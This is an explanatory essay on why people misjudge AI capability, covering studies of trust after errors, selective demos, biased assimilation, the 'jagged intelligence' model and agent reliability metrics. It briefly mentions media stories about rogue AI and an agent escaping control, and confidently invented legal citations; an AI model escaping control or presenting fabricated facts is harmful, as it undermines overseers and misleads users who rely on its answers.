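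The AI was presented to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and to another 58 as a "black box" that the instructions described in neutral terms. In the Morgan group, 34 percent used the AI for everything and 55 percent made the best choice, compared with 15 and 73 percent in the black-box group. Most people in both groups learned that the AI was better at only one kind of problem, so projection can't have been complete for them. But the human-like presentation seems to have made this harder to learn.

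In an earlier round with 309 participants, Dreyfuss and Raux had also found that fewer people used the black box for everything, but they had not found that more people made the best choice. They suspected that participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the later round. The evidence that a human-like presentation encourages overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that a neutral one leads to the best decision.

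### Equally useless answers

The same researchers ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey chooses from a set of human-checked answers, so when it errs, it typically gives a good answer to a different question. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

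Dreyfuss and Raux selected five pairs of answers from real conversations that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They measured reasonableness by asking parents how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. Another step had 905 current or expecting parents each read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Of these participants, 451 saw the more reasonable useless answer from each pair used, and 454 saw the less reasonable one.

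Both groups lost confidence in Dewey after the errors, but the unreasonable errors lowered estimates of its accuracy by 80 percent more and trust by 75 percent more. When participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles, 49 percent chose the chatbot after reasonable errors and 39 percent after unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second used the chatbot. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is much firmer evidence.

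Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange error is no better evidence of Dewey's overall quality than an understandable one, because the chatbot's measure of similarity differs from a human's and most of its answers are very useful. This is plausible for Dewey, but they didn't compare several chatbots to see whether those with stranger errors are also wrong more often. Participants had seen only five answers, so they couldn't know this either.

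Raux suggested in an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025) that developers might train models to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most. This would help people who reject a good system because of a few odd errors. But like patching famous questions, it could also raise trust more than reliability.

### From one answer to the next

The parenting and mathematics experiments each covered one subject. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied inferences across 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, moral questions and logic puzzles. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which a person who sees one answer forms a belief about another.

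Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people kept their original estimate. Most people learn nothing about a model's arithmetic, for instance, from seeing it answer a question about a television comedy. So the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change beliefs, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. Because of this selection, the study's 18,972 responses don't show how often people would change their minds with ordinary questions.

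People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81 percent of the time. When the researchers applied it to 10,000 random pairs, it predicted a 46 percent chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. One participant explained a change by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

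Some of these inferences failed badly. After seeing Llama-2, a 2023 model, answer an economics question correctly, people became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Llama-2 also worked out where Claire was playing after some soccer players swapped positions, but not where Alice was playing in an almost identical puzzle.

Vafa and colleagues also compared inferences about models with inferences about people, using only high school chemistry and logic questions. Participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. Their estimates matched actual success rates more closely for people than for models. When they were confident that an answer would be right or that it would be wrong, they were correct more often if a person had given it. Prejudice against machines can't explain this difference, because participants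 didn't know whom they were judging and applied the same rule to both. But the comparison is small, since the human answers came from only 15 people.

### Larger models and costly mistakes

A more capable model can perform worse in practice if people misjudge what it can do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but trusts the stronger one with all mathematics. If the three subjects come up equally often, the weaker model correctly answers every question it receives, while the stronger one gets a third of its questions wrong.

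To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. For a single question, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's belief that it will be right. A larger α gives more weight to confidence in wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent for α = 1 and 99 percent for α = 99. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average.

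GPT-4 scored highest with the 50 percent threshold, at 0.569, but lowest with the 99 percent threshold, at 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest with the 99 percent threshold, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the beliefs are BERT's predictions, and the gap between the best and worst scores is only 0.013. Second, the score doesn't measure total harm. With α = 99, it depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that a model got wrong, and dividing by the highest possible average removes the effect of how many answers were wrong. GPT-4 could therefore score worst even if it made far fewer mistakes than Alpaca. The result suggests that people are no better at spotting a stronger model's weak points, and perhaps slightly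 worse, but it doesn't suggest that a careful user should prefer the weaker model.

### When people see ten results

If people expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do, its errors on easy tasks should discourage them from using it more than its errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) preregistered this prediction, but their experiment with 577 American adults, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not confirm it.

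Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects to succeed 60 percent of the time and doesn't mind risk should bid 30 cents.

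| Errors in ten diagrams | Bid if the same success rate continued | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

More errors clearly reduced bids, but the kind of error made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones. Before rounding, the gap was closer to 1 cent, with a margin of error of about 2 cents either way. This rules out the 5-cent effect the researchers had planned to detect, but not a smaller one, and two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents.

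The amount of evidence participants saw is one of several differences that could explain why Dreyfuss and Raux found an effect and Anthis and colleagues did not. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, even participants who saw only one failed diagram also saw nine successes, and everyone got a summary with the percentage of errors. People who know the error rate have less need to guess it from how silly one error looks. Someone who sees a single screenshot on social media doesn't know the error rate, and is closer to the situation of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants, who revised their estimates after a single result.

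The studies also measured different outcomes. Dreyfuss and Raux asked about hard problems, while Anthis and colleagues averaged bids over easy, medium and hard diagrams. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams might bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. So the average difference could be small even if difficulty strongly affects what people expect from each task.

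Both experiments paid participants for good judgment, so the mere presence of incentives can't explain the contrast. But a bid reflects a dislike of risk and doubts about one's own ability to write the description, as well as a belief about the tool, and those other factors could hide a modest change in belief. In a questionnaire, easy errors lowered people's opinion of how useful AI is significantly more than hard errors did. The parents' choice of link counts against this explanation because it was also behavior rather than opinion and did depend on the kind of error, although the choice cost them nothing.

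Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five errors on easy tasks reduced bids significantly more than five errors on hard tasks. People who followed AI more regularly showed no such difference, perhaps because they had already learned that AI fails at easy things. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be tested again.

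Bids also fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, while the error rates alone would suggest a fall of 20 cents. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured a similar caution directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. After each result, people changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. This is consistent with Dreyfuss and Raux, because people can respond too little to evidence in general and still give too much weight to whether a task looks easy.

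Confidence also carried over from one task to the next. Participants who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard is too strict for real chatbots, because a newer model is often better at many things, so success at one task can be weak evidence of ability at another.

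### Whether people forgive machines less

Projection means judging a machine by the same rule as a person, whereas "algorithm aversion", a term from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, means judging it more harshly. MIT's *How we really judge AI* summarizes their finding as people being less forgiving of errors by AI than by humans. Later evidence is mixed. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that people were on average about a fifth of a standard deviation less favorable to AI than to the alternative, with large differences between contexts. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging AI would be more favorable than one judging the alternative about 44 percent of the time. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a 2025 review in Psychological Bulletin, argues that people prefer AI when they think it is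 more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer humans.

These averages measure whether people generally prefer humans, not whether they react more harshly to a machine's mistakes, so they don't directly test the 2015 claim. High expectations might produce a harsher reaction even in people who don't dislike machines. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that users may want perfect predictions from an algorithm. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 43 percent of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100 percent, compared with 14 percent of those for a person. One wrong answer refutes an expectation of 100 percent, but it gives someone who expected 64 percent, the average estimate for a person, much less reason to be surprised.

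## Why skeptics and enthusiasts collect different examples

Two people who judge AI by the same rule will still disagree if they have seen it do different things. Skeptics mostly collect failures, while enthusiasts mostly collect successes. They may be using different products for different work, judging the same evidence by different standards, or sharing whatever brings them attention or money. A collection of screenshots looks much the same whichever explanation is right, so finding the cause takes other evidence.

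### Different products and different work

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports that he blamed the gap partly on people who judge AI by a single session with ChatGPT's free version. Karpathy himself was spending 16 hours a day giving commands to AI agents. Axios offers a journalist's sketch, not a survey, of three groups among the public: power users, who run agents around the clock; doubters, who still associate AI with glitchy chatbots and viral failures; and resisters, who believe they know where AI is going and want no part of it.

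The products did differ a great deal. That same month, Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, although people might expect the AI they can talk with to be the smartest. He quoted Karpathy's remark that voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while the best coding agent OpenAI sold could spend an hour reorganizing an entire code base. Karpathy gave two reasons for the agent's progress. One is that programs can check code automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. The other, which is unrelated to how hard a task is for a machine, is that businesses pay well for coding tools, so the largest share of a company's team works on improving them.

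OpenAI replaced the voice model in July, as Willison reported, but in Husk's video two months later, the new model miscounted the e's in "seventeen".

Even people who count every attempt can disagree if they use AI for different things. Suppose a company's models have these success rates:

| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Coding jobs | 50% | 90% |
| Everyday questions | 93% | 95% |

A programmer who uses the models for coding 80 percent of the time has seen their overall success rate rise from 59 to 91 percent. Someone who asks only everyday questions has seen it rise from 93 to 95 percent, which is hard to notice. The programmer will say that AI has transformed their work, and the everyday user will say that AI has hardly changed, even though both can be reporting their results accurately.

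Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* (2025) similarly argues that the best models already give near-perfect answers to a wide range of questions, so those answers can't get much better, however much the models improve at harder work. This explains why some people see little progress, but not why others keep running into errors.

In a March 2026 report cited by Axios, Anthropic found that experienced users try harder tasks than newcomers and succeed more often. Easier tasks therefore can't explain their success, but practice might. People whose first attempts went badly may also have given up, which would leave a group with a better record even if nobody had learned anything. Either way, long-term users will have more successes to show.

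Programmers who use the same tools for the same work often disagree about them, so differences in experience don't explain everything. In *No One Knows Anything About AI*, Newport gives two accounts of automated programming that lead to very different conclusions. The engineer Charity Majors, whom Willison (2026) quotes, describes enthusiasts and skeptics who work on the same software, often in the same team. The enthusiasts see sudden leaps in what a team can do, while the skeptics see colleagues releasing code faster than anyone can read it, until nobody understands the system and the engineers on call burn out. Majors thinks both are right, and that "there is no natural feedback loop" connecting them.

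These teams are only partial evidence against the explanation from experience, because teammates can see different results from the same tool on the same project. The person who asked an agent for a feature sees a success when the agent finishes it, but the person on call may see the same feature fail three months later.

### Judging the same evidence differently

People also tend to accept evidence that agrees with them and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't, which psychologists call biased assimilation. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment, on 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before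 and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the results for half of the students, so that each method supported each conclusion equally often.

Each group rated the study that supported its view as more convincing and better conducted. Because of the swap, differences in the quality of the methods can't explain this.

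The students also said that reading the studies had strengthened their original views, moving the two sides further apart. Later research casts doubt on this finding. Miller and colleagues, in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), found little sign of such polarization when they compared people's attitudes before and after reading, instead of asking them how their attitudes had changed. Guess and Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), ran three large survey experiments, including one on capital punishment. The evidence tended to move people on both sides in the direction it supported, so people can apparently judge a study unfairly and still learn something from it.

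Biased assimilation would lead a skeptic to dismiss an AI demo as staged but accept a failure as revealing, while an enthusiast would accept the demo and blame the failure on a bad prompt. Any of these judgments may be correct. Google left typed hints out of its Gemini video, and better prompts turned many of Gwern's early failures with GPT-3 into successes. A better sign of bias is that someone checks successes for hidden help but doesn't check failures for bad prompts, or the reverse.

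People can disagree about a single demo without being biased. Suppose a company is five times as likely to release a video if its robot can do the task shown as if it can't. Before seeing the video, a skeptic thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the robot can do the task, and an enthusiast thinks the chance is 80 percent. By Bayes' rule, the skeptic should move to 21 percent and the enthusiast to 95 percent. The skeptic can still reasonably say that the video is probably staged, but should be less skeptical than before.

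A skeptic who already doubts a company may dismiss its demo video as staged, then treat the video as further proof that the company has nothing real to show. This counts the original doubt twice, first as a reason to dismiss the video and then as evidence from it. An enthusiast makes the same mistake by blaming a failure on the prompt without checking, then citing it as another case of critics who don't know how to use the model.

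Testing for this bias is difficult. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), participants rated the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI, to test whether people with a low opinion of AI writing would rate the AI text lower even when the quality was comparable. Such a result would suggest bias, but it could also arise if people who are good at spotting weak arguments had formed a low opinion of AI after finding weak arguments in its writing. The swap that Lord and colleagues used would give a clearer answer. Researchers could describe the same test of a model to skeptics and enthusiasts, tell half of each group that the model had passed and half that it had failed, and ask everyone how good the test was.

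### Selective use of studies and quotations

In 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known skeptics, cited an MIT study in The New York Times as finding that 95 percent of companies that tried AI pilot projects got little or no return. The newsletter Understanding AI replied that this failure rate applied to custom tools for businesses. Pilots with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful implementation 40 percent of the time, which is much better but still less than half, so it is weak evidence for enthusiasts too. Understanding AI concluded that companies were in the early phases of learning to use a new technology, as factories once were with electric motors. This may be true, but a single year's success rates can't show it, because a technology that never became useful would also have low success rates at the start.

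Readers also portray sources as more extreme than they are. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) reports that people used Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* to argue that AI was stupid and wouldn't do anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain that "normal" didn't mean trivial, and later wrote that they expected AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks.

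Something similar happened to a quotation in a Financial Times article that asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". The policy researcher Miles Brundage had told the newspaper that people would naturally focus more on AI's applications than on abstract ideas like human-level AI, but added that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The article at first printed only the first half. The newspaper later added the rest, according to *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects rapid progress. An unbiased editor could have made the same cut to save space, but it made Brundage seem more skeptical than he was.

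### Marcus and Mowshowitz on examples

Marcus has used individual errors to make a more careful argument than his critics sometimes suggest. In Fortune (February 2025), he wrote about Grok 3, which Elon Musk had promised would be "the smartest AI on the earth" and which used 15 times the computing power of its predecessor. Marcus "quickly found a wide array of errors", including a confidently worded claim that a magnitude 5.6 earthquake had struck Billings, Montana, on February 10, when there had been no such earthquake.

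If so much extra computing power had nearly eliminated errors, they should have been hard to find. The word "quickly" therefore matters, because it gives a rough idea of how long Marcus searched. His examples are fair evidence that errors persisted, but he has years of practice at finding weak spots, so even a quick search can't show whether the error rate had stayed the same or fallen by half.

By November 2026 Marcus was making a different claim. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still calls language models unreliable but acknowledges "an argument that things are improving". He doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are spending, and screenshots of successes or failures can't settle that question. He also worries about AI despite his skepticism. In September, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) accused the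 leading companies of doing something "incredibly dangerous" without public consent, although Marcus doesn't worry much about human extinction.

Mowshowitz thinks weak evidence has led people to overrate some models and underrate others. In January 2025 many people panicked about DeepSeek's r1, a Chinese model that he considered good but well behind the best. He blames, among other things, a misleading story that it had cost only six million dollars, an attractive app that displayed the model's reasoning, and an unfamiliar style that made it seem better than it was. He argues that similar factors led people to underrate GPT-5. The router was broken, many people wrongly judged the fast version instead of the slower reasoning version, and the name led them to expect a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since GPT-4 in models with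 other names.

He defends the model but concedes that its release was botched and overhyped. He also quotes Dave Kasten, whose friends ask him about AI policy, as saying that "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. This is one person's anecdote, but the people it describes can't have based their opinion on much experience of their own.

Saying that critics tested the wrong version can be as evasive as saying they used the wrong prompt. The Financial Times quoted Kapoor as finding GPT-5 cheap and fast, and described its performance as mid-tier across different tasks. Mowshowitz answered that this was the version for ordinary users. That was true, and ordinary users had good reason to want to know how well it worked. One person can rate the product most people get while another rates the best model a company sells, and both can be right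 if they say which one they mean.

Commenters on Mowshowitz's site, thezvi, have noticed the problem too. One complained that "hypers" and "skeptics" both quote the headlines of weak studies "as gospel". Another wrote that the newsletter itself "seems like filtered evidence".

### Wrong answers that people want

Some people collect absurd answers without meaning to prove anything. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that people who ask questions such as how many rocks they should eat already know the answer. They want something to talk about, so a sensible answer would disappoint them.

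Sarkar therefore distinguishes an answer that is superficially correct, meaning true, from one that is "discursively correct", meaning it gives the asker the conversation piece they wanted. The advice to eat a small rock every day is false but discursively correct. Once an answer is famous, other people ask the same question to join in the joke, which works only if the system reliably gets it wrong. Google said that practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat until the screenshots spread. That claim is easy to believe, although Google had an interest in making it.

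The joke also depends on imagining a victim, a naive user who might ask the question sincerely and believe the reply. Sarkar suggests that people who share the answer partly see themselves in this user and laugh to distance themselves. Such answers can also reassure workers who worry about being replaced, as in the line "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!"

Sarkar does not mind the public or the press enjoying these answers, but objects to researchers using them as examples of incorrect behavior. The essay describes a workshop talk on responsible AI that consisted of little more than screenshots of silly answers. Sarkar argues that such examples take time and space from failures that hurt people, and make the serious examples beside them look frivolous. Researchers who use them also treat mischievous questions as a method, although they have more systematic ways to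 look for faults. Sarkar concludes that researchers should stop using absurd answers this way, but can still study them as a social phenomenon.

The essay is a cultural analysis based on examples from 2024, and Sarkar did not survey people about why they asked. He guesses that "probably zero" of those who repeated the famous questions needed the answer. This is plausible for the question about rocks but less so for the one about pizza, since a cook might well want to know how to stop the cheese sliding off. Sarkar acknowledges that less obvious errors can mislead people who ask sincerely.

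An asker's motive also doesn't change what the system did, so Sarkar may be right about why people share wrong answers, but the answers are still wrong. Google's system treated a joke as advice, and it could make the same mistake with a sincere question about health. The car wash question became popular as a joke, but Li and colleagues built a controlled test around it and found a real weakness in handling objects that must be at the destination.

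Sarkar's advice is stronger when the subject is harm. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch and that convincing false answers are the bigger problem. The invented cases in the Mata lawsuit got past two lawyers because they looked real. An absurd answer can give researchers an idea for a test, as the car wash question did, but it poorly illustrates the errors most likely to hurt someone.

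It also distorts the picture of what kinds of errors occur. Suppose a model makes 1,000 subtle errors and 10 absurd ones, and users post half of the absurd errors but only one in a thousand of the subtle ones. The public will see five absurd errors and one subtle one, although 99 percent of the model's errors were subtle.

### Marketing and commentary

Sarkar's analysis also fits many product launches. Few people who watch a robot paint a picture of a bridge need a painting, but the video succeeds if they talk about it. Companies have more money at stake than people who post jokes. In an interview summarized by Understanding AI, Karpathy says he believes the need to raise funds has pushed AI leaders to make unrealistic promises about the pace of progress, though he describes himself as very optimistic about technology overall.

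Seeing only a model's best outputs can distort an enthusiast's idea of what is normal. Suppose output quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 15. The best 1 percent of outputs score above 85, so someone who sees only those will think the model is at least 35 points better than it usually is. If the next model averages 70 with the same spread, its best 1 percent will score above 105. People will be used to the old model's best work, so they will share the new model's most surprising results, and the enthusiast's impression will again be at least 35 points too high.

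Failures can spread widely, as the advice to put glue on pizza and the miscounted r's in "strawberry" did, although people who make this argument sometimes also claim that failures are too dull to spread. The worst 1 percent of outputs score below 15 for the first model and below 35 for the second. A skeptic who sees only those outputs will underestimate each model by at least 35 points. The skeptic and the enthusiast may both notice that the second, newer model is better and still disagree by at least 70 points about how good it is.

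The press does not consistently favor either side. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) reported that AI companies were unsure how to show the benefits of their products while social and mainstream media were full of horror stories about rogue or ruinous AI. These stories are bad publicity, but many of them also suggest that AI is very capable. An article about an agent escaping control may attract as many readers as one about a chatbot that can't spell, but it gives them a higher opinion of AI's abilities.

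Commentators have an incentive to lead with examples that suit their audience, whether failures for skeptics or successes for enthusiasts. This doesn't prove that they are insincere. If rewards were the main reason for their choice of examples, they would probably give a more mixed picture in private than in public, but nobody can check that from their posts. Statements that go against a writer's own case are some evidence of sincerity. For example, Marcus acknowledged that models may be improving, and Mowshowitz described the GPT-5 release as botched, although both statements gave their opponents something to quote.

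## Why examples say little about trends, and what says more

People who see only a model's failures may not notice even a very large improvement. Suppose that the failure rate on ordinary questions falls from 20 percent to 2 percent and then to 0.2 percent over three generations of models, and that the public asks each generation 5,000 questions. The search formula then gives:

| Generation | Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures | Average tries until the first failure |
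|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | over 99.99% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Second | 2% | over 99.99% | 100 | 50 |
| Third | 0.2% | over 99.99% | 10 | 500 |

If the public is interested in only about ten silly answers at a time, it will see about ten from each generation of models, even though the third model fails only a hundredth as often as the first. Growing use hides the improvement further. If people ask the third model 50,000 questions, they will find about 100 failures, as many as they found in the second model.

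The last two columns show the trend, but a screenshot contains neither number. Before GPT-4 came out, Marcus offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to it. Alexander turned the bet down in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same thing. Since the skeptic and the optimist both expected failures, finding them couldn't settle their disagreement, but a bet on how many of 500 ordinary questions GPT-4 would get wrong might have.

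Even someone who knows all three failure rates can describe the pace of change in two ways. The success rate rises from 80 to 98 to 99.8 percent, which looks like a slowdown because the gain shrinks from 18 points to 1.8. But the failure rate falls tenfold each time, which looks like steady progress. A person who checks every answer anyway will hardly notice the second improvement, but a company that runs a million unchecked jobs will have 2,000 failures instead of 20,000.

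### Better demos from the same model

Demos can improve while the model stays the same. If the quality of a model's outputs follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 10 outputs will average about 73 points, the best of 100 about 88, and the best of 1,000 about 99. If a company picks the best of 10 attempts for one launch video and the best of 1,000 for the next, its model will seem to have improved greatly.

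One extra attempt can change whether a model appears to pass a test. In 2022 Alexander gave several image models five difficult prompts and looked at ten pictures for each. According to Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Google's Parti got two prompts right, and its first correct picture for a third prompt was the eleventh.

A larger budget sometimes brings a real gain in ability. If a system makes a thousand attempts at a proof and a program picks the valid one, the system has solved the problem, even if the underlying model is no better than last year's. But when a person has to pick the best of a thousand videos, that person supplies part of the ability. Either way, a claim about progress in the model requires comparing models at the same budget.

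### A bridge with uneven spans

Selection explains why failures remain easy to find, but not why ordinary users keep running into surprising ones without looking for them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers an explanation that works even when a system improves everywhere.

Imagine all possible tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number, and these numbers wander at random along the line, so that answers to distant tasks tend to differ more than answers to neighboring ones. The AI system knows the right answer at some scattered points. Between two of them it makes the best estimate it can, which is to draw a straight line from one known answer to the next. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from the left end is

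d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap, where the system knows the answer, and reaches X/4 in the middle. It averages X/6 over the gap, so longer gaps have larger errors. If a user's task is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, its chance of falling in a particular gap is also proportional to the gap's length. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why people who arrive at a bus stop at random tend to arrive during one of the longer intervals between buses.

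Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons are the known points. The planks between them sag, and longer spans are more dangerous. If 2-meter and 8-meter spans alternate, an engineer who averages them gets 5 meters. But someone walking across covers 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span the walker is on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A walker who wants that average to be below 6 meters should not cross, even though the engineer's average suggests that the bridge is safe.

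Now double the number of pylons, so that each span is half as long.

| | Spans | Engineer's average | Walker's average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bridge | 2 m, 8 m | 5 m | 6.8 m | 1.36 |
| Twice the pylons, in the same pattern | 1 m, 4 m | 2.5 m | 3.4 m | 1.36 |
| Twice the pylons, with all the new ones in the long spans | 2 m, then three of 2.67 m | 2.5 m | 2.53 m | 1.01 |

Doubling the number of pylons in the same pattern halves every span and the average error. But the walker still spends 80 percent of the way on spans four times as long as the others, so the relative unevenness does not change. If the known points are scattered at random, the average gap that users experience is twice the average across all gaps, however many points there are.

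Someone who complains that AI is as uneven as ever could therefore be right about a system that has halved its errors. The improvement still matters, since the cautious walker can now cross. (The jaggedness index uses the spread of human scores as its unit, not the machine's own average error, so it could fall even while the ratio in the table stayed at 1.36.)

The result depends most on the assumption that new knowledge arrives in the same pattern as the old. In the last row of the table, developers find the longest spans and put all the new pylons there, and the bridge becomes almost even with no more pylons than in the second row. Gans calls this kind of improvement regularity and lists ways to achieve it, such as collecting data on neglected subjects or training on groups of known failures. Patching a single famous question is like adding one pylon, so it changes the bridge very little.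 A reasoning mode could also make performance more even because, as Gans models it, extra computation caps the error and so helps most in the longest spans.

The model also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Real users probably ask most often about subjects that people have written a lot about, where the known points are dense, so they may land in long gaps less often than Gans's figures imply. People who hunt for failures target the long gaps. The assumption that answers wander at random matters less, because the error formula depends on it but the inspection paradox does not. Gans's theoretical argument shows that steady improvement and persistent surprises are compatible, but it doesn't show how closely any real system resembles the bridge.

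### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A demo shows that a system can succeed at a task at least once. Someone who wants to leave the task to an agent needs it to succeed every time. If an agent succeeds on a share p of independent tries, the search formula gives the chance of at least one success in k tries, which researchers write as pass@k. The chance that all k tries succeed, which they write as pass^k, is pᵏ. For five tries, the two are:

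| Success rate on one try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The chance of at least one success in five tries and the chance of five successes in a row respond to progress at different stages. As the success rate on a single try rises from 1 to 10 percent, the chance of at least one success rises from 5 to 41 percent, while five in a row remains nearly impossible. Between 50 and 90 percent, the chance of at least one success hardly changes, while the chance of five in a row rises from 3 to 59 percent. Someone who watches demos will therefore notice the early progress but miss much of the later progress, while someone who needs dependable work will notice little until late.

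The table assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. If an agent always succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures equal 70 percent. That agent is much easier to use than one that succeeds 70 percent of the time on every task, because people can learn which tasks to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency by running every task five times. They tested agents built on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 18 months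 of releases. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, resistance to small changes and the agents' ability to judge their own success. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

In their own summary of the findings, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, gave outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated runs end the same way, as 30 to 75 percent. Four readers then noticed a mistake in the formula, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. It was meant to give partial credit to a task with mixed results, but gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree. The published percentages were therefore, in effect, the shares of tasks that an agent either passed all five times or failed all five times. The corrected score for a task is

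consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Five failures out of five also score 1, so an agent can lose consistency by improving. If it goes from never completing a task to completing it four times out of five, its accuracy on that task rises from 0 to 80 percent and its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. The tracker's current table of 15 agents shows roughly this pattern:

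| Agents | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The least accurate one | 17% | 0.80 |
| The next ten | 28% to 71% | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| The four most accurate | 75% to 80% | 0.81 to 0.87 |

Consistency may therefore have improved slowly partly because agents that used to fail nearly every time now sometimes succeed. The share of tasks that an agent completes five times out of five would be a better measure for a user who cares only about success.

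This can't explain the other weaknesses. Agents usually handled technical faults such as server errors, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. On one benchmark, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The tests may overstate consistency, because the researchers turned off random sampling wherever they could, and ordinary users often leave it on. They also used only one software setup per benchmark, and another might have given different results.

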